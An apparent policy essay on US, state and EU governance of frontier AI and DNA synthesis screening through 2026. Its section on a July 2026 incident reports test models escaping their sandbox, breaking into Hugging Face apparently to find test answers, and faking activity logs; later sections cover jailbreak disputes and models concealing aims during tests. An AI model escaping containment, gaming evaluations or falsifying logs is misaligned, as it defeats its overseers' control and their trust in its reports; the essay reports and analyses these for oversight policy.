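One part of the order is hard to reconcile with the view that little changed. It concerned companies that make custom DNA and other *nucleic acids*, the molecules that carry genetic information. A customer sends a sequence as a computer file and receives the physical molecule. Researchers use this service to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone could also use it to obtain the genes of a dangerous virus. *Screening* for such misuse means comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is.

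*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. This makes screening unusually valuable against AI-assisted bioweapons. An AI model might help with the design or the instructions, but the user still has to obtain the material. Screening works the same way whichever model they used, including an open-weight model or a foreign one that American law does not reach.

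Screening was voluntary at first. The leading synthesis companies agreed on a common protocol in 2009, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) cites a 2015 report which found that companies widely followed this guidance. To reach the companies that didn't, the report suggested requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, which would give every company a strong reason to screen. By one estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding.

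The Biden administration adopted this approach in April 2024, when the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying from companies that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the OSTP framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers had to screen sequences of 200 or more *nucleotides*, the "letters" of the genetic code. From 13 October 2026, they would have had to screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

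In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had called for the framework, which put the framework's standing in question, according to Mehta and Hopkins. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August with no replacement.

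Accounts differ on what researchers had to do in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order cancelled the funding requirement and left the next steps unclear. ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* saying only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Even if the old requirement was still formally in force, suppliers had little reason to invest in meeting rules that the government had promised to change.

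The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a policy that is in several ways stronger than the one it replaced. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. The policy also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

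Enforcement is stricter too. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's guide *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, NIST will test the screening systems and the suppliers. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and bar the recipient from federal money for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

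The full requirements apply from October 2027. On Biden's timetable, the basic requirement would have started in April 2025 and the 50-nucleotide standard in October 2026. If the framework had no practical force after May 2025, the policy change delayed full basic coverage by up to two and a half years and the 50-nucleotide standard by about one year, while AI models were becoming more capable.

It is much less clear how much danger the delay added. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently, so the gap probably mattered most among the smaller suppliers. Someone seeking dangerous material would prefer those suppliers, so a small share of the market could account for a large share of the risk. Nobody has published an estimate of how many suspicious orders went through because of the delay.

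The new policy offers some support for the view that the shift to AI opportunity lowered risk. If it catches more dangerous orders every year from 2027 onwards, it could eventually make up for the earlier delay. But the shift doesn't deserve credit for the whole improvement. The 2023 order had already called for verifiable screening, and had told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests of the screening systems and report on them every year. If Biden's policy had continued, it might also have led to independent testing, without the interruption.

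Enthusiasm for AI also seems unlikely to have caused the delay. The May 2025 order called for stronger enforcement and wider coverage, not deregulation. Mehta and Hopkins mention that cuts to staff and budgets stalled biosecurity work at the health department, though the science office was responsible for the replacement. The January revocation weakened the framework, and slow administration seems to have caused much of the remaining delay.

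### The gaps that only Congress can close

The new policy still applies only to recipients of federal money, so private laboratories, companies and individuals who take none can buy from suppliers that do not screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The May 2025 order aimed to extend screening to such research, but NTI finds no mechanism in the final policy to enforce this.

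*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes other weaknesses that biosecurity researchers have found in the policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes it but warns that a determined attacker could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says it covers only new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories could still be misused. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but is unsure that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time.

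The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design software. Whether developers have duties may matter increasingly, because NIST has warned that current screening tools might miss some new sequences designed with AI. The United States also has no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme covering listed pathogens and toxins.

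Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the whole market. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026, and the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge them into a single law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, with the Commerce Department issuing binding rules within a year of enactment. It hopes the law will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

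The bills have unusual support from the companies they would affect or benefit. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA synthesis companies, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in the safeguard because they would benefit from it without having to operate it. Synthesis companies that already screen have a different reason to support a mandate, since they now compete with rivals that save money by not screening. Until a law passes, the requirement remains an executive policy, which a later administration can revise.

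## Binding rules in US states and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have all passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers, and a US president cannot revoke these laws by executive order. If they replace the oversight that the federal government gave up, then the third premise of the raised-risk reading, that nothing else fills the gap, is false. They replace much of the reporting that the 2023 executive order would have required, and in some respects they require more. But neither California nor New York gives officials the power to stop a release, and according to California, the first serious incident after its law took effect fell outside the law's reporting rules.

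### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the 2023 order used, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

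A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July 2025 analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these frameworks. Companies only have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

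So each company chooses how strict its framework is, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it published. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first public dispute of this kind, over OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework called for, which OpenAI denied. The drawback of such a rule is that companies can reduce their risk of violating it by promising less.

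Other information goes confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The report can be very brief. Under the codified text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

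Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

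### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version omits this ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law.

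Some differences remained. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers must file disclosures with the state as well as publish a framework, which Davis Polk, another law firm, counts among the act's main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 New York had received no information under it and had no case to enforce.

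### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The rules apply to American companies that put such a model on the European market.

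Besides disclosure, Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the models against theft, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the code, they send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model by the time they release it. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the act.

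The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, so by December 2026 it had held that power for only four months. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The delays the Commission proposed in late 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and left the duties for models in place.

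| | Federal proposal of 2024 | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations; very large clusters | Models above 10²⁶; most duties only for revenue above $500 million | As in California | Models above 10²⁵, and others the Commission designates |
| Notice of training plans | Every quarter, for the next six months | None | None | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold |
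| Safety framework | None | Public | Public | To the AI Office, under the code |
| Test results | Red-team results to the Commerce Department | Public summaries | Public summaries | Model report to the AI Office, under the code |
| Security of weights | Answers to the department's questions | Part of the framework | Part of the framework | Duty to protect the model |
| Incident deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
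| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | No | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation in many cases |
| Power to stop or withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Never finalised | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

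### What governments now learn

In 2024, American officials had the answers to one confidential federal survey and whatever developers shared under voluntary agreements. California now has a standing right to receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. The proposed federal rule covered training plans and test results but did not require a separate report on risks from internal use. In Europe, the AI Office receives model reports that can contain far more information than California's summaries. The public also gets documents that companies were previously free to withhold.

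The clearest loss is advance notice. Neither state will learn of a training run six months before it starts or be told where the largest computing clusters are. The EU's rules come closer to providing advance notice, since a developer usually knows before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, but that notice goes to the European Commission. No US federal agency has a right to California's reports either. The state may share incident reports with the federal government but does not have to (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's emergency services office is also less able than a federal agency with access to classified intelligence to judge whether a test result points to a usable biological weapon.

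Companies largely produce the evidence about themselves, as they would under the federal proposal, and California requires only a summary of "any assessment" they happen to make. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Office can run its own evaluations.

### The first serious case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with their safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the software separating the test from the internet to escape, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions in four days.

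The hack was close to the loss of control that safety advocates had warned about, but SB 53 did not require anyone to report it, at least as the state reads the law. At the hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

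The state's reading may be too narrow. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. About two weeks after the hearing, researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding might have brought the incident within the law, but officials did not have it on 10 August. They needed details from the company to know whether it had to give them any.

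Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model, even if nobody was injured, which makes the code a better fit for this sort of incident. But the EU duties apply to models on the European market, and one of the two models was unreleased, so it is uncertain how far the duties would have applied.

OpenAI itself concluded that California's law was too weak. The company had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

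On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets governments act against threats to the community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

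Neither of the suit's legal grounds is SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. The older laws carry a much smaller penalty than SB 53, $2,500 per violation, but they let the attorney general ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could constrain a developer more than anything in SB 53, but it would come months after the harm, and only if the state wins. Because California could have brought such a case without any AI statute, the suit is better evidence that general law still applies to AI companies than that the new laws filled the gap.

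### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws on subjects that the Constitution lets it regulate, a power called *preemption*. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban would not have replaced state safety rules with federal ones, so it would have left frontier developers with almost no binding American rules on catastrophic risk.

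Trump next tried to block state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to agree.

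The White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with its legislative framework, which asked lawmakers to override state rules on frontier AI development without creating a new federal regulator. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that offered more in exchange. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

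Overriding state law would not necessarily raise catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not require audits, so a federal law requiring two a year might reveal more than the reports it replaced. The ten-year ban would have blocked state laws without putting federal requirements in their place.

None of these attempts had removed the frontier laws by late 2026. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treated Colorado as the test case in court, but Colorado passed its 2024 AI law to prevent discrimination in automated decisions, not catastrophes. The privacy group EPIC was still contesting each federal move at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Illinois has also joined the states with such laws. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* names Illinois legislator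 Daniel Didech, along with the Californian and New York sponsors, as an author of the country's first AI safety laws.

### Whether the threat weakened the laws

Both state laws lost provisions before they were signed. California's lawmakers dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames lobbying by the technology industry for weakening the bill. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths in the July version to 50 in the final law.

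In New York, Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the bill's changes to pressure from the industry. Hochul signed it eight days after Trump's order, so she does not appear to have backed down in response.

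The federal threat may still have weakened the state bills indirectly. Trump complained mainly about 50 conflicting state regimes, and New York's obvious defence was to copy California's weaker text. Companies could also bargain harder with a state when they had some hope that Washington would override its law. Both effects are plausible, but industry pressure is enough to explain most of what the bills lost, and the same pressure had defeated a stronger bill before Trump took office.

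### SB 1047 and the question of credit

Senator Scott Wiener introduced that stronger bill, California's SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and a way to shut a model down completely. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the dangers the bill addressed were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

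SB 1047 might have dealt better with the Hugging Face attack. Wiener believes it would have covered the incident, which is plausible because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But the 2025 shift to AI opportunity did not cause the loss of this protection, because a Democratic governor vetoed the bill while Biden was still president.

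The bill's history also counts against the claim that federal withdrawal caused the state laws. California was trying to regulate frontier models almost a year before Trump returned to office. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations, as Senator Scott Wiener explained in his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

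There is also some evidence for the claim. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said that the federal government "lags behind". Wiener announced the expansion of SB 53 on 9 July 2025, eight days after the Senate struck out the ten-year ban. A standard argument against SB 1047 had been that such rules should come from the federal government. Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter, still holds that view, but it gives a governor much less reason to wait now that the federal government has said it does not intend to regulate. The turn probably made the state laws somewhat easier to pass, but it wasn't the reason anyone wrote them. The EU's act was already law before the turn.

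The revocation left a smaller gap than it would have on its own, whether or not the 2025 shift prompted the state laws. If California and the EU would have acted anyway, a finished federal reporting rule would have duplicated part of what they now collect, so losing it mattered less than it seems. If the shift prompted the states to act, their laws offset some of the damage it did. The gap that remains is mostly a lack of early warning, independent checking and, in the United States, a statutory power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

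## The return of federal control over model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export control law to take two models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at the White House's request. Seventeen months before the June action, the same president had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on the grounds that it burdened developers. If his administration has now restored the oversight removed in the shift to AI opportunity, the shift may have affected catastrophic risk only briefly. Whether it did depends on what prompted the reversal and which dangers the new controls cover.

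### Mythos and the abandoned draft

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not release to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human specialists, Quartz (2026) reports. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of *zero-day vulnerabilities*, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system. Attackers who know of such flaws can exploit them before a repair is ready. Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme named Project Glasswing, and offered up to $100 million in free use to give defenders a head start.

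Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill with code. If that is right, any developer whose models get better at programming will end up with a model that can hack as well, whether it means to or not. Anthropic could hold back its own model, but it could not stop other developers from releasing theirs.

Officials reacted within weeks. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that on 5 May the US testing centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House was also drafting an executive order. The draft companies saw in mid-May called on developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though other reports say 90 days was the maximum.

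Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, Lawfare reports. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly objected to the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation: "I really thought that could have been a blocker." Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) adds that the concern was losing ground to China. So even after Mythos, the argument behind the shift to AI opportunity was strong enough to stop a voluntary review.

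### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which limits the review to 30 days. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development will qualify. It can then give the government access and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who will get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

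The developer may decline all of this. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find problems. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

Other parts of the order may do more for security than the review. They direct agencies to strengthen government networks, extend defensive tools to organizations such as rural hospitals and local utilities, and set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it with any model, including models that no American official has tested.

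### The directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, it turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner of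 both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell who was right.

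More advance testing might not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before Fable's launch, and that testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that gives access to a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, and suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

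### Why lawyers dispute the legal basis

The government did not publish the directive. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* reaches the same conclusion. The argument for the government runs roughly as follows:

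1. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export technology that has both civilian and military uses.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is the *deemed-export* rule, and it explains how a directive could reach Anthropic's own offices.
3. The department can impose the requirement on one company through a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It has often used such letters to block chip sales to China.

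It is unclear what Anthropic exports. The model's weights most clearly count as technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet. A control on weights would mostly have affected foreign researchers at Anthropic, possibly including people needed to fix the fault.

A second candidate is the model's output. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled, so an answer that helps a foreign user build such a tool could be an export. But this would justify blocking only those answers, not every conversation with a foreigner. Rozenshtein argues that to defend the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagree about whether they did.

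The government could instead treat any remote use of the model as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend them to such use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law was inadequate.

Just Security adds that the letters normally concern particular customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and says it is aware of no precedent for one covering every foreign national. Others would prefer to challenge the letter on free-speech grounds. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes an argument that courts should give weight to the technology being a large *language* model, though national security would make such a case hard to win. Rozenshtein still regards the export framework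 as plausible on its face. Anthropic objected but complied, and the return of access did not resolve the legal questions.

### OpenAI's limited preview

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies on 26 June, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving customers one at a time.

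OpenAI did not think the model had crossed the most serious cyber threshold in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wide release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

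### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline but would not describe the contents. White House staff previewed the framework for companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participants would get the details. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

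Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the accompanying index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records in the index, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

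The index cites a draft executive order from 24 May as the legal authority for the framework, and the government is withholding that draft too. The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could withhold it.

### What the government can do now, compared with 2023

| | Under the 2023 order | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the NSA director designates after classified cyber tests |
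| Legal duty on developers | Answer a confidential survey; regular reports proposed | None under the June order; obey any export directive |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Voluntary agreements with at least five; up to 30 days under the framework |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Early customers | The developer's choice | Officials help choose them |
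| Withdrawal of a model | Never tried | Once, through an export directive |
| Public rules | Proposed reporting rule published | Framework secret |

The government clearly had more power over releases in late 2026. It may have had less power to get information from companies, because they did not have to announce training runs or hand over the results of their own safety tests.

Little of the difference comes from new law. Congress passed the export statute in 2018, so Biden's Commerce Department could have tried the same kind of letter, but it never had to deal with a model like Mythos. If Biden's policies had continued, officials would probably have had the same emergency power in 2026, plus a reporting system and whatever else they had built by then. It is therefore hard to credit the 2025 shift with the new controls.

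### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a "de facto licensing system" in which the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for GPT-5.6 on 8 July. He also argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

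In the June order, Trump expressly ruled out reading the framework as a mandatory licence, which is one argument against calling it a licensing system. OpenAI calls its cooperation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had no choice. A normal licensing system would also apply to every company in the same position and let rejected applicants appeal.

Conner's description fits the release of GPT-5.6 well, but it is less clear whether it fits a whole system. The emails naming trusted partners suggest that officials kept vetting early users through the summer, but the government has not disclosed which models the emails covered or whether it has ever refused a release. For catastrophic risk, the label matters less than whether a company with a dangerous model could ignore the government, and after June 2026 a company could not count on being able to do so.

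### The argument that the turn corrected itself

These events suggest that the administration relaxed oversight while models were not yet very dangerous and tightened it when one was. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the catalyst was models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale, such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. This inference supports the little-changed reading, because risk would have been higher for a year or so, when it was low anyway, and the total would hardly have changed.

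The speed of the response is good evidence for this. The June order came eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and the export directive came less than ten weeks after it. The Biden administration spent nearly 15 months on its reporting rule without finishing it. In 2026, officials also acted against the wishes of some of the president's most prominent supporters in the technology industry.

But the government learned about Mythos easily, because its developer held the model back and announced the danger. A less cautious company might have released a similar model first and let others discover what it could do. There is no evidence in the record from April to June that federal officials would have spotted the problem in time. The regular reports of test results that the 2023 order was meant to produce would have been most useful in dealing with such a company.

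Cyber danger is also unusually easy to detect. Testers can count the software flaws a model finds and check that an attack works before anyone gets hurt. It is harder to tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a model that conceals its aims may pass its tests. Waiting for clear evidence of danger before acting could work for hacking but fail for pathogens and concealed aims.

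The correction in June was real, but it did not end the shift toward AI opportunity. The administration still wanted as little delay as possible. Trump opened his order by praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of its predecessor, and the review was a third as long as in the draft he had refused to sign. Three days after the order, he signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI for national security.

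### The argument that control came back in the wrong form

One could also conclude the opposite, that the return of federal control did not undo the damage, because it came late and in secret, had a narrow aim, and included few protections against political use. These complaints do not deserve equal weight.

The weakest of them is that the controls came late. No public evidence shows that a model with Mythos's abilities reached the public before April 2026, so it is hard to name a release that earlier controls should have stopped. Officials may have lost time they could have used to prepare, for example by keeping experienced staff at the testing centre.

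Secrecy is a more serious problem. Some of it is reasonable, since attackers would learn from a published test of hacking ability what to aim for, and developers would learn what to train for. But Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether the review applies to them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, the participants or the reasoning behind any result. Other companies then cannot learn from a failed test, and independent researchers cannot check whether a pass means much. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that the framework might stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would threaten the kind of testing that Britain did on Fable. Officials reportedly told the US testing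 centre to pause its public reports on models.

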